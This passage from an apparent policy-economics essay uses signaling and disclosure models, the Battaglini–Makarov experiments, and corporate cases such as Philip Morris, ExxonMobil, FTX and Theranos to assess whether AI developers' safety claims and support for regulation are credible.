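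They also found that a speaker can often convey more by combining public and private messages than by using either alone. For instance, a company might commit itself to a broad position publicly, then give each audience further details privately.

### Laboratory tests

Battaglini and Makarov (2010), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, tested the two-audience model on 48 Princeton students. In each round, a computer tossed a coin and showed the result to one player, the sender, who reported heads or tails and could lie. The other players chose an action without seeing the coin. Everyone could see how the payoffs depended on the coin and the actions.

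The students played 18 rounds in pairs, then 20 in groups of three, in which the sender had to give both receivers the same message. Each three-person game combined two of the two-person games, so the researchers could see what difference the second receiver made. Roles and groups changed at random every round.

In pairs, senders told the truth 96.5% of the time when honesty was in their interest. When it wasn't, the model predicts uninformative messages, which with a coin would be true half the time. The messages were true 60% of the time, and receivers acted on 69% of them. Senders were somewhat more honest, and receivers more trusting, than the model predicts.

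Adding a listener changed how honest senders were, as predicted:

| Game | Truthful messages in private | Truthful messages in public | Prediction for public messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual discipline | 43% and 63% | 94% | 100% |
| One-sided discipline | 96% and 72% | 92% | 100% |
| Subversion | 97% and 72% | 80% | 50% |

There is one private figure for each receiver. Senders behaved as the theory predicts in all ten of Battaglini and Makarov's comparisons between private and public games. But subversion was weaker than it should have been, since four in five messages were still true.

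Receivers behaved as the theory predicted in eight of the ten comparisons. The clearest exception was the one-sided discipline game, where the receiver whose interests conflicted with the sender's acted on the message only 17% of the time, even though it was nearly always true. These receivers seem to have noticed their own conflict with the sender but overlooked that the other receiver gave the sender a reason to tell the truth. Lawmakers could make the same mistake if they dismissed a company's claim as self-serving without asking how it would hurt the company with investors.

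Receivers made fewer mistakes as they gained experience, especially in the more complicated games. But they knew everyone's payoffs and saw the coin at the end of every round. Lawmakers rarely have either advantage, so they may learn more slowly.

Other experiments give more reason for caution. Drugov, Hernán-González and colleagues (2013), in their own *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, also found that public communication disciplined speakers, but much less than the theory predicts. Li and Peeters, in *Cheap talk with multiple strategically interacting audiences*, studied an established company that wanted two potential competitors to think the market was small. Each competitor's best choice depended on the other's, which Farrell and Gibbons had ruled out. The company's messages contained some truth and the competitors learned from it, but the number that entered the market was no more efficient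 than without messages.

de Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) let senders burn money as well as talk. Senders preferred to rely on free messages. When their interests moved further from the receiver's, talk tended to break down, and the senders with the most favorable information began burning money to make their claims more believable. This suggests that observers should expect costly signals where free statements have stopped working.

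### When investors and competitors watch the same decision

*Simultaneous Signalling to the Capital and Product Markets* (Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein, 1988) also finds, as Frankel and Kartik do, that a second audience can make costly actions less informative. It considers a company that knows more about its prospects than anyone else and has to choose how to raise money. Investors and a competitor both see its choice. If the choice reveals good prospects, investors may offer better terms, but the competitor may respond in a way that reduces the company's profits.

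They found that the reasonable equilibria are the ones with the highest expected profits, before financing costs and averaged over all types of company. Suppose half of companies have strong prospects and half have weak ones. A strong company earns 10 if the competitor can't tell which type it is and 7 if the competitor can. A weak one earns 4 if the competitor can't tell and 5 if the competitor can, because the competitor then leaves it alone. Average profits are 7 when both types raise money in the same way (pooling) and 6 when they raise it in different ways (separating), so the model predicts pooling. Earlier work had concentrated on separating equilibria, but in this model all the reasonable equilibria are often pooling ones.

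An AI developer with unusually good safety methods might describe them only in general terms in a safety policy or a draft law, because details would help competitors copy them. It would then look the same as a company with nothing to describe. Similar documents from several developers are therefore weak evidence that their practices are similar.

### Reputation, repetition and unknown preferences

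Farrell and Gibbons deliberately left out reputation, which might make a speaker tell the truth even when doing so is against its short-term interest. Their model also has only one round of talk, whereas AI developers speak to the same lawmakers year after year and expect to need them again.

Repetition helps most when listeners eventually find out whether a statement was true. *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (Pei 2020) studies a patient speaker who talks to a series of listeners who don't know how much the speaker dislikes lying. If the listeners think this dislike might be almost strong enough to outweigh the gain from a lie, the speaker can do about as well as if they could commit in advance to a rule for what to reveal.

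Such a rule need not require complete honesty. Suppose 40 of a company's 100 models are safe, and a regulator will approve any model that is at least 80% likely to be safe. A company that could commit to a rule would call all 40 safe models and 10 of the unsafe ones safe. The regulator would be right to approve all 50, because 80% of them are safe, but 10 unsafe models would get through. A good reputation may show that a company is honest often enough for people to keep believing it.

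Listeners may also have to give something in return for honesty. In *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025), the equilibrium that is best for the listener is one where the speaker tells the truth and the listener chooses a compromise between their interests. A legislature that always answered candid admissions with the harshest rules available would probably hear fewer admissions. The punishment for lying must also be one that the two sides won't later agree to drop, which may be hard to arrange when a government depends on a company's technology.

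All of this works better for claims that outsiders can check. They may learn within months whether a company ran the tests it described, but may never learn whether its warning about a catastrophe was sincere, especially if the catastrophe doesn't happen. Reputation also matters less to a company that has a very large amount to gain at once, as it might just before an IPO.

The two-audience model also assumes that everyone knows what the speaker wants from each audience. In practice, lawmakers may not know whether investors reward safety or punish it. Suppose they think the first two rows of the earlier table are equally likely, and that the company has an even chance of having strong practices. A strong company will say it is strong in either case, while a weak one will say so only if investors reward safety, and will otherwise admit it is weak. The claim is therefore twice as likely to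 come from a strong company as from a weak one, and should raise lawmakers' estimate of the chance that the company has strong practices from 50% to 67%.

*Strategic Symbolic Politics* (Foster 2020) examines costless, inconsequential public acts, such as making campaign statements and cosponsoring bills, as possible attempts to show a group that the sender shares its preferences. An AI developer's endorsement of a bill that is sure to fail could be such an act. The endorsement might still be informative about the developer's preferences if it offended another audience the developer cared about.

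### Promises about the future

Developers also say what they will do. Farrell and Rabin suggest two tests for such statements. A statement is self-signaling if the speaker wants people to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if being believed gives the speaker a reason to do what they said.

One of their examples, in which two hunters decide whether to cooperate, can be adapted to companies considering a slowdown. Suppose each of two AI developers gets 9 if both slow down and 7 if neither does. If only one slows down, it gets 0 and the other gets 8. A developer that promises to slow down, and is believed, will want to keep its promise because 9 is more than 8, so the promise is self-committing. But a developer that secretly intends to race would also like its rival to slow down, since it would then get 8 instead of 7. It would make the same promise, so the promise isn't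 self-signaling.

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that promises like this shouldn't be believed. Farrell and Rabin took his argument seriously but suspected that talking would still help a good deal. If racing alone were worth 10, however, a developer would gain by breaking its promise even if its rival believed it, and talk alone would give neither developer a reason to slow down. How much weight to put on Altman's and Musk's quick support for Amodei's call in September therefore depends partly on how much each company thought it could gain by racing while the others waited.

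## What does voluntary disclosure show, and what does silence show?

Developers can also support their claims through voluntary disclosure, which means releasing checkable information that no rule requires, such as the results of a safety test that outsiders could rerun. A company with bad results would risk exposure if it published false ones, but it can publish nothing, so observers have to decide how to interpret silence.

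Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, asks readers to imagine they are considering buying shares in a new offering. The company's officers present an audited financial statement, an earnings forecast that their bankers have reviewed and an impressive demonstration of new technology. All of this may be accurate, but the officers chose what to show.

### Unraveling

In 1981, Milgrom and another economist, Sanford Grossman, published separate versions of the argument that people can't hide information by staying silent. Suppose each developer has a safety score between 0 and 100, with every score equally likely, and a file of test results that proves it. Everyone knows the file exists, publishing it is free, and each developer wants the highest rating it can get.

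If only developers scoring above 90 published, observers would rate the silent ones at 45, which is their average. Everyone between 45 and 90 would then gain by publishing. Once they did, the silent developers' average would drop to 22.5, and everyone above 22.5 would gain by publishing too. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until observers take silence to mean the worst possible score.

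Smith proves in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* that silent developers cannot have different scores in equilibrium. If they did, some would score above the average for silent developers and would do better to publish.

A developer that scores 80 on safety has the same reason to publish its results whether or not it is committed to safety. Even complete disclosure would therefore show how good companies' safety results are, but not what they would give up to improve them.

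### When publishing is costly

Real companies withhold a lot of information. One explanation, from a 1983 model by the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia, is that disclosure has a cost. The company may have to pay someone to check the evidence, or competitors may learn from it.

Suppose a developer's payoff is its rating, minus 20 if it publishes, and call the lowest published score T. Silent developers have scores from 0 to T, so observers rate them at T/2. A developer at exactly T does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so T − 20 = T/2 and T = 40. Developers above 40 publish, and observers rate the rest at 20. A developer at 35 stays silent even though a rating of 20 is too low, because publishing would leave it with 15.

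At a cost of 50, even a perfect developer gains nothing by publishing. Everyone stays silent, and observers learn nothing from it.

*Discretionary Disclosure* describes a later result of Verrecchia's, that more precise evidence lowers the threshold for publishing because withholding it does more damage (*Discretionary Disclosure*, 2001). Suppose safety tests are so unreliable that the ratings they justify range only from 25 to 75, with every rating in that range equally likely. If publishing still costs 20, only developers whose results justify a rating above 65 will publish. That is one in five, compared with three in five when the tests are accurate. Better tests would therefore make silence more revealing, even if no law changed.

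The cost of a disclosure also depends on how competitors respond to it. Smith distinguishes good news that discourages competitors, such as a technical breakthrough, from good news that encourages them, such as strong demand for a product they also sell. Companies have good reason to publish the first kind but may hide the second. A developer that fears imitation could still publish its safety scores and withhold only the methods behind them.

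### When there may be nothing to publish

Another accounting scholar, Ronald Dye, offered a different explanation in 1985. In his model, publishing can be free, but some companies have no evidence and cannot prove that they have none. Companies with bad results can therefore stay silent and be mistaken for companies with no evidence.

Suppose a quarter of developers have no test results. The threshold for publishing is then 33⅓. Another quarter of all developers have results below the threshold and conceal them, so each group makes up half of the silent developers. Those without results average 50 and those concealing them average 16⅔, so a silent developer is rated 33⅓, the same as one that publishes a result at the threshold.

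| What observers know | Who publishes | Share that publishes | Average score of silent developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has results, and publishing is free | Everyone | 100% | None are silent |
| Publishing costs 20 | Scores above 40 | 60% | 20 |
| Publishing costs 20, and tests are unreliable | Results justifying a rating above 65 | 20% | 45 |
| A quarter of developers have no results | Scores above 33⅓ | 50% | 33⅓ |
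| 4% of developers have no results | Scores above 16⅔ | 80% | 16⅔ |

The last row suggests that a law could increase disclosure without requiring it. If every developer had to run certain tests, observers would know that the results existed, and companies would find it harder to keep good or middling ones private.

A developer can also keep its excuse for silence by not running a test. For the *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, had experts grade nine AI companies. The index found that none had conducted human uplift trials, controlled experiments that measure how much a model helps people cause harm, on the flagship models it assessed. The companies can truthfully say that they have no results, but an outsider can't tell whether they avoided the trials because of the expense or because they didn't want to know the results.

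*Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) argues that a company may also stay silent because it doesn't know what its audience wants. A developer unsure whether investors prefer caution or speed can't be sure which of its safety results they would see as good news.

### Which safety claims can outsiders check?

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, addressed this problem when many AI companies were adopting ethics principles that outsiders had no good way to test. They defined verifiable claims as falsifiable statements whose likelihood of being true can be assessed with evidence and arguments. They pointed out that airline passengers rely on the technologies, laws and institutions behind aircraft manufacturers' safety claims, not on publicity campaigns. Their proposals included outside audits, rewards for finding flaws, shared reports of incidents,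 and red teaming, in which people deliberately look for ways to misuse a system.

They also acknowledged that outsiders can't verify every important claim, and a claim to have a safety commitment is probably one that they can't.

Test results are the easiest evidence to check. If a developer releases the code and prompts it used, other people can repeat the test on the public model, though they may still not know how earlier or internal versions behaved. A low score on a test of dangerous capabilities may mean that the model is harmless or that the testers didn't try hard enough to bring out what it could do.

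Outsiders can often confirm that a reported incident happened, but not that the developer reported every incident. A developer with few reported incidents may have safe products or poor monitoring. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers had a similar problem when assessing whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation at these companies.

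Security is even harder to disclose, since a full description of how a company protects its models could help a thief. Brundage has suggested that neutral auditors could confirm a claim without releasing the evidence behind it. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), he and 47 co-authors developed this idea into four levels of assurance, from audits over a limited period to continuous checks that should work even if a company tries to deceive the auditors. The audits would use confidential information and cover internal use of AI, information security and how a company makes safety decisions.

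Current practice is mostly at the bottom of this scale. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) describes the lowest level as some outside testing with limited access, much like the evaluations developers already use. The Future of Life Institute found in July that almost no company had a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offered outside testers payment. The evaluation group METR has since reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, accepts that outside assessments can help confirm safety claims but says they can't replace a company's internal processes.

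### What developers disclose now

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering how they build, test and distribute their main models. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024.

That drop probably exaggerates the change in companies' behavior. The researchers had replaced more than half of the indicators and made some of the others stricter. Only seven companies submitted reports, compared with 14 the year before, so the researchers compiled the other six reports, including Anthropic's, from public documents. But some companies had stopped publishing information they used to release.

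Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four published risk tests when they released the model. Only IBM provided the code and prompts to reproduce its risk tests. Wan and colleagues point out that impressive capability results help to sell a product, whereas reporting risks could invite lawsuits. This fits Verrecchia's model, in which companies publish less when publishing costs them more.

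IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, and xAI scored 14. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the sample all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little incentive to get an excellent one. They may also have more to lose by disclosing their methods. IBM put the cost of building its model at about $10 million, so its methods are probably worth less to competitors than those behind the most capable models. A company's rank in the index is therefore a poor guide to how committed it is to safety.

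The Future of Life Institute more recently gave Anthropic a B+ for information sharing, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, Meta a D+ and xAI a D. Anthropic was the only company to publish both its system prompts (the standing instructions given to a chatbot) and a specification of how its models should behave. But the institute had to assume that companies' official reports were truthful.

These grades also reflect more than disclosure. Reviewers considered each company's engagement with safety legislation, and whether it had endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. A good grade isn't independent confirmation that a company's support for regulation is sincere, because that support may have helped earn the grade.

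### How much to read into silence

Silence is strong evidence of bad results only if observers know that the company has the evidence and could release it without much harm to itself. Training data doesn't meet the second condition, because copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing it. Only IBM disclosed its sources of licensed data in the 2025 index. A company's silence about its training data is therefore weak evidence about safety.

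Eight of the 13 companies described in general terms how they protect their models from theft. They include Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding other information. Wan and colleagues think a description this general does little or no harm to security, so the other five companies have a weaker excuse for not providing one.

By Bayes' rule, silence can be much stronger evidence against a company when the missing information was easy to provide. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an observer initially thinks a company is 50% likely to be committed. If 60% of committed companies and 80% of uncommitted ones would stay silent about their training data, silence lowers that estimate to about 43%. If only 5% of committed companies but 50% of uncommitted ones would withhold some other evidence that is easy to provide and obviously available, silence lowers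 the estimate to about 9%.

A change in a company's behavior can reveal more than silence alone. In 2026 xAI failed to answer the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time, though it presumably knew from earlier surveys how to gather the information. But the survey went out in April, while SpaceX was approaching its share sale, and companies often become more careful about what they say before going public. Anthropic was also preparing for an IPO and did respond, which makes that explanation less convincing but doesn't rule it out.

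Companies sometimes volunteer bad news too, and Smith notes that they do so more often than the standard models can explain. They may want a reputation for candor, or fear that investors will sue them for hiding problems. OpenAI, for example, disclosed that there had been a period of broad internal use before outsiders finished testing. No other company in the Future of Life Institute's index explained how its external testing related to internal use, so OpenAI received a specific criticism that the others avoided. Observers who count only visible faults will penalize the companies that reveal them.

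### Disclosing, pledging and supporting a law

A developer can publish its own evidence now, pledge to publish it later, or support a law that makes every developer publish. These acts have different costs, and a company may have good reasons to do one but not another.

A pledge to publish is most informative if a developer makes it before seeing the results. In the example where publishing costs 20, a developer that will publish whatever it finds has to pay even in the 40% of cases where it would rather have stayed silent, which costs it 8 on average. The pledge also gives observers more reason to be suspicious of later silence, because they were expecting results by a certain date.

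Pledges about safety practices often leave outsiders with little to check. Wan and colleagues cite a study of 16 companies that made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, including one to protect their models from theft. By the end of 2024, 11 had published nothing about how they were doing this. Some companies first released such information in response to a request for the transparency index, so specific questions from outsiders may have led to more disclosure than the original pledge did.

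Supporting a law can be easier than disclosing alone. As Brundage points out, a legal requirement means that no company has to take the commercial risk of sharing information by itself. Suppose again that publishing costs 20 and observers rate silent developers at 20. A law would force silent competitors to publish too. If what a developer learned from them were worth 15 to it, its net cost of publishing would fall to 5. A developer with a score of 35 gets 20 by staying silent and would get 15 by publishing alone, but 30 under the law. It can therefore sincerely support a law requiring disclosures that it currently refuses to make.

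None of this depends on whether the developer is committed to safety. An uncommitted developer at 35 would gain just as much, and one at 90, which already publishes, would gain 15. Every developer above 25 would benefit from the law. Their support mainly shows that they expect their results to look better than the rating they would get for silence.

Anthropic's support for state transparency bills can be interpreted this way, because the company already publishes more about safety than most of its competitors and a disclosure law would probably require them to change more.

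A developer with a score of 10 would get 5 under the law instead of 20, so it would support the law only if it cared about something besides its own rating and costs. Outsiders usually can't see the score in advance, but a history of serious incidents or poor grades from independent reviewers may give them some idea. Support for mandatory disclosure is much better evidence of a safety commitment when it comes from a company that expects the results to embarrass it.

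## Why would a firm without a safety commitment support regulation?

A company that cares only about profit will support a law if it expects to earn more with the law than without it. It may also support a law that would cost it money, if it gains enough from looking responsible or thinks the law will never pass. Different reasons lead companies to want different laws, so the details a company fights for are some evidence of its reasons.

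### Raising rivals' costs

A law that costs a company money can still increase its profits by costing competitors more. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss to drive rivals out of business and perhaps profit later. Raising rivals' costs can increase profits immediately, even if every rival survives, because rivals will produce less and the company can charge more or sell more. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard that excludes rivals and costs the company almost nothing. Critics who accuse AI developers of regulatory capture, or bending regulation to their own advantage, often mean something like this.

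Their model has one dominant company and many small competitors. The dominant company is sure to gain from a rule if, with its output unchanged, the rule raises the market price by more than it raises the company's average cost. Suppose the dominant company has 60% of the market, and a rule adds $10 to a small competitor's cost of producing one more unit. Suppose also that a 1% rise in price reduces total sales by 1% and increases the small competitors' output by 2.5%. The price will rise by about $5, so the dominant company gains if the rule adds less than $5 to its average cost. If customers refused to pay any more, the price wouldn't rise and the rule would only add to the company's costs.

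A rule that requires every company to build a testing laboratory works differently, because the laboratory costs the same however much a company sells. The rule may not change existing competitors' prices, but it can force small companies to close and discourage new ones from starting. Salop and Scheffman also point out that a rule can increase profits across an industry even if it raises everyone's costs equally, provided newcomers can't easily enter and customers have few alternatives. Companies may therefore have a commercial motive even when the whole industry supports a rule.

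A company with this motive wants compliance to be expensive for others, so it can be expected to oppose public funding for small competitors' tests and keep its own testing tools to itself. A company with a safety commitment would be glad to see others comply cheaply and might give its tools away. A company's position on exemptions is harder to interpret, because a committed company could also object to exempting small competitors if their products were just as dangerous.

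### Which companies backed climate regulation?

In *The Enemy of My Enemy*, Kennard (2020) applied this idea to climate policy, where some companies lobby for laws that raise their own costs. In her simplest model, two companies sell the same product, and regulation raises their costs per unit by different amounts. A company gains from regulation only if its cost per unit rises by less than half as much as its competitor's.

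In the example below, regulation adds 4 to the competitor's cost per unit. Each company would earn 16 without regulation.

| Cost added to the company | Company's profit | Competitor's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.8 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 16.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 11.1 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

A small cost advantage isn't enough to make regulation profitable for the company. At an added cost of 3, the company takes some business from its competitor, but not enough to make up for its own higher costs.

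Kennard tested the idea on a 2009 cap-and-trade bill, which would have limited US greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit them. The bill passed the House but stalled in the Senate. She collected data on 8,216 publicly traded US companies in 276 industries, and counted a company as a supporter if it reported lobbying and publicly backed the bill. To estimate how much the bill would cost a company's competitors, she measured how many of them were in areas that relied heavily on coal for electricity or had coal reserves.

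Companies whose competitors faced high costs were more likely to support the bill. When either measure was one standard deviation higher, the probability of support was about 70% higher, from a low starting rate. The coal intensity of a company's own area had no significant effect. Missing data reduced the two analyses to 2,722 and 531 observations, and Kennard warns that the results are only correlations. But concern for the climate alone can't easily explain them, because it shouldn't depend on where a company's competitors buy their electricity.

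The aluminum producer Alcoa, for example, supported the bill and had long-term contracts for hydroelectric power that covered nearly 70% of its smelting. Its competitor Noranda, whose only smelter depended on a utility that burned mostly coal, lobbied against the bill and threatened to move to Mexico.

Companies can also discover only after a law passes that it benefits them. Xcel Energy, Colorado's largest electricity provider, opposed a renewable energy standard that voters approved in 2004. It then found that the standard was a much greater burden on its main competitors, which ran older natural gas plants, and in 2007 it joined a successful campaign for a stricter one. An observer who saw only the second campaign might have thought Xcel was committed to clean energy.

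### Getting a milder law

A company may also support a law because it expects a stricter one otherwise. A law that requires only what the company already does stops competitors from saving money by doing less, and may satisfy people who would otherwise demand more. A company with a safety commitment might support the same law, perhaps to make good practice universal. The two companies should differ in how they respond to proposals that go beyond their current practice, including proposals to let a regulator tighten the rules later.

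Companies sometimes regulate themselves for the same reason. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) models an industry that can reduce pollution voluntarily before the public decides whether to campaign for a law. Campaigning takes time and money, so the industry can prevent a campaign without offering everything the public wants.

In a simplified version, suppose a strict law would be worth 10 to the public and campaigning for it would cost 3. Voluntary measures worth 7 would then be enough to prevent a campaign. If campaigning cost more than 10, the industry could do nothing and still not face a campaign. If it cost only 1, the industry would have to offer measures worth 9 to prevent one, and might prefer to fight the law.

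Maxwell and his co-authors used this theory to explain why US releases of 17 toxic chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, although no regulation required it. States where more people belonged to conservation groups had lower releases, even after the researchers corrected for the possibility that pollution itself affects membership. They think a disclosure requirement that began in 1987 also made the threat of regulation more serious in most states.

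Modest measures seem to reduce demand for strict ones. The experiments in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* presented voters, activists and government officials with voluntary environmental programs. Relatively modest programs made all three groups less inclined to seek tougher regulation, especially when every company in the industry had joined. A company's support for a mild law could plausibly have the same effect. If a company supports a mild law to head off a stricter one, its support should weaken once that threat has passed.

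In a federal country, states may already have stricter laws. A company can then support a mild national law that overrides them, which is called pre-emption. The 1965 law that put health warnings on American cigarette packs is a well-known example. It also prohibited state and local controls on cigarette advertising, and the United States still had the weakest warnings in the world 44 years later (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, *Compromise or Capitulation?*, 2009).

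A company with a safety commitment could reasonably want a single national rule, since complying with 50 different laws can be expensive without making anyone safer. But it should want that rule to be at least as strict as the state laws it replaces, or to let states go further. The same test applies to pre-emption clauses in AI bills.

The cigarette warnings also gave tobacco companies a defense against lawsuits, because they could argue that smokers knew the risks. A company that complies with a government standard can often make a similar argument, so it may support regulation to limit its liability. To test for this motive, lawmakers could specify in the bill that compliance is no defense in court and see whether the company still supports it.

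### Reassuring customers and investors

Regulation can also help a company by leading people to trust its products. A bank's customers, for instance, needn't examine its accounts if they believe a government agency has done so. A company with safe products benefits from this trust, but one with hidden problems may benefit even more, because its customers would leave if they knew about them.

A company can gain some of this trust just by asking for regulation, before anyone has inspected it. One useful test of its motives is whether it also lets outsiders check its conduct while the law is pending, since a company that only wants to reassure people will try to avoid inspection.

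### Philip Morris and the FDA

In 1996 Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, and four competitors sued to stop the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from regulating tobacco. The Supreme Court ruled in the industry's favor in March 2000. Shortly afterward, Philip Morris began calling for FDA regulation that was "tough" but "reasonable".

McDaniel and Malone (2005), in *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, examined the company's reasons for supporting regulation using internal documents that a legal settlement with 46 states had made public. They found about 3,000 relevant documents, most from 2000 and 2001. The company's head of corporate affairs had told its directors that regulation was part of a plan to be accepted as a normal, legitimate corporation. The company also thought that some form of regulation was inevitable and that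 the Republican Congress of 2001 would write a milder law than a future Democratic one. In the company's own polling, the share of adults with an unfavorable view of it fell from 50% to 35% after they learned that it supported FDA regulation.

Philip Morris used focus groups to decide how to explain its support for regulation. Participants found business reasons more plausible than moral ones, so the company emphasized stability and predictability, and the need to ensure that only informed adults chose to smoke. A company's frank statement that a law would be good for business may therefore be as carefully chosen as an appeal to principle.

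The company's proposals would have left the FDA with limited powers. It said publicly that the agency shouldn't be able to remove all nicotine from cigarettes or make them taste unappealing. Internally, it also wanted text-only warnings, without pictures of disease. The company didn't mention in its published proposal that it insisted on keeping the 1965 pre-emption clause, but its chief lobbyist told Senate staff that the company would do everything in its power to kill any bill that repealed the clause.

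Philip Morris also concealed how closely it was working with lawmakers. In June 2001 it told the *Washington Post* that it did not back a House bill on FDA regulation, but its public relations firm appears to have prepared talking points, letters and a newspaper article for the bill's sponsor. One of the company's lawyers said other tobacco companies' opposition was useful because it made the effort look less favorable to tobacco. Competitors' opposition therefore does not by itself prove that a bill is strict.

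The documents don't fully explain Philip Morris's motives. In 2004 the company supported a broader bill alongside several public health groups. McDaniel and Malone suspected that it knew the bill would fail, but they had no internal documents from that year. Their suspicion also can't explain why the company supported the law that passed in 2009, which required large graphic warnings and let states regulate tobacco advertising.

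A firm without a safety commitment might support regulation to protect its market share. Philip Morris's main rivals opposed the 2009 tobacco law because they thought its restrictions on new products would protect Philip Morris's position, according to the Associated Press's *Congress passes historic tobacco bill*. MoneyWeek's *How Big Tobacco will benefit from US anti-smoking laws* gave investors a similar reason to buy shares in Altria, Philip Morris's parent company. The law also imposed a fee on the industry that the Congressional Budget Office expected to reach $712 million in 2019, but a market leader might accept that cost in return for less competition.

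### ExxonMobil and the carbon tax

ExxonMobil spent years casting doubt on climate science. In January 2009, shortly before Barack Obama became president, its chief executive, Rex Tillerson, endorsed a carbon tax. *Inside Exxon's playbook*, an investigation by Greenpeace's journalism unit, Unearthed, notes that he presented the tax as an alternative to Obama's cap-and-trade plan. In 2013, after cap and trade had failed in Congress, Tillerson said he would not support introducing a carbon tax at that time. One would expect this from a company trying to head off a stricter law, although Tillerson's stated reason was that technology and less intrusive policies could still deliver gains.

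ExxonMobil later resumed its support. In May 2021 a reporter from Unearthed, posing as a recruiter, recorded a video call with Keith McCoy, a senior ExxonMobil lobbyist in Washington. McCoy said that a carbon tax was "not going to happen" and that supporting it gave ExxonMobil a "talking point" when people asked what the company was for. He also described weekly contact with the office of Joe Manchin, an influential Democratic senator, as part of an effort to remove climate measures and tax increases from an infrastructure plan.

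The recording isn't conclusive evidence of the company's intentions. Axios' *Exxon lobbyists' unfiltered climate remarks caught on video by Greenpeace* (2021) also quotes McCoy as saying that ExxonMobil would support a carbon tax bill if someone proposed one. The company's chief executive, Darren Woods, condemned the remarks and said McCoy had not helped to develop its policies. McCoy apologized and said he had not represented the company's positions accurately. House Oversight Committee Republicans (2021) asked for the unedited video to judge the remarks in context.

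ExxonMobil's lobbying records provide evidence that doesn't depend on what McCoy meant. In *Analysis of the Fossil Fuel Industry's Legislative Lobbying and Capital Expenditures* (2021), the House Oversight Committee's Democratic staff concluded that four large oil companies, including ExxonMobil, had not matched their public support for carbon pricing and the Paris climate agreement with meaningful action. According to figures from the analysis reported by Nordot, ExxonMobil disclosed lobbying on the Paris agreement once between 2015 and 2021, but disclosed lobbying against a bill to repeal tax breaks 74 times. Chevron had lobbied on carbon pricing bills eight times since 2011, less than 1% of its lobbying.

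These counts treat a brief meeting and a long campaign as equal. A company might also see little point in lobbying for a bill that has no chance of passing, and Kennard's model predicts that companies will spend almost nothing on pro-regulation lobbying when policymakers have no interest in regulating. But a company that wanted a carbon tax could have worked to improve the tax's chances. Public support with hardly any private lobbying is better evidence of concern for reputation than of a wish to see the law pass.

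After an investigation of almost three years, Democrats on the House Oversight and Senate Budget Committees (2024) accused ExxonMobil and other oil companies of deceiving the public and investors about climate change and undermining efforts to reduce emissions.

### FTX and Theranos

Philip Morris and ExxonMobil were profitable public companies. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and Theranos, a blood-testing company, were private and depended on money from investors, so they needed people to believe in them.

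FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, testified before Congress in favor of regulation and became the best-known supporter of the Digital Commodities Consumer Protection Act. Senators Debbie Stabenow and John Boozman introduced the bill in August 2022. It would have given the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, authority over trading in digital commodities such as bitcoin. Some people in the crypto industry thought the bill would favor centralized exchanges like FTX over decentralized services, which run on software without a central operator.

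Meanwhile, FTX was secretly letting Alameda Research, a trading firm Bankman-Fried also owned, use FTX customers' deposits. When customers rushed to withdraw their money in November 2022, FTX was about $8 billion short and filed for bankruptcy. A few days later, Bankman-Fried told a journalist that his talk about good regulation was just public relations. In 2023 a jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

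FTX supported a bill that would have required exchanges to keep customers' money separate from their own, which FTX was not doing. Such support would normally be a costly signal, but not if the company expects to avoid detection or if the law won't cover the part of the business where the problem is. Most of the missing money belonged to customers of FTX's international exchange, while the bill was about US markets.

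Theranos said it could run many medical tests on a few drops of blood. At the time, the FDA generally did not review tests that laboratories developed for their own use, and Theranos relied on this exemption to sell its tests. Yet its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, publicly supported FDA oversight of such tests and said Theranos was voluntarily submitting its own. In July 2015 the FDA cleared Theranos's herpes test, and the company promoted the clearance as proof of its technology's quality.

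That October, the *Wall Street Journal* revealed that Theranos was running most of its tests on conventional machines from other manufacturers. Its own device was unreliable, and the company later voided two years of the device's results. In 2018 the SEC accused Theranos and Holmes of raising more than $700 million through fraud, and in 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors.

Theranos submitted some evidence to a regulator, while FTX's endorsement involved none. But investors could learn little from the clearance of one test about the many others Theranos sold. A partial inspection can help a dishonest company more than no inspection if people assume it covered everything.

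These four cases can't show how often companies support regulation insincerely. Outsiders know about them because a settlement, an undercover recording or a collapse exposed what the companies were doing. Nobody has a comparable reason to investigate companies whose private conduct matches their public positions.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 scientists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed they threatened health, but it opposed regulation for the next decade. It also largely stopped research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when new restrictions seemed unlikely.

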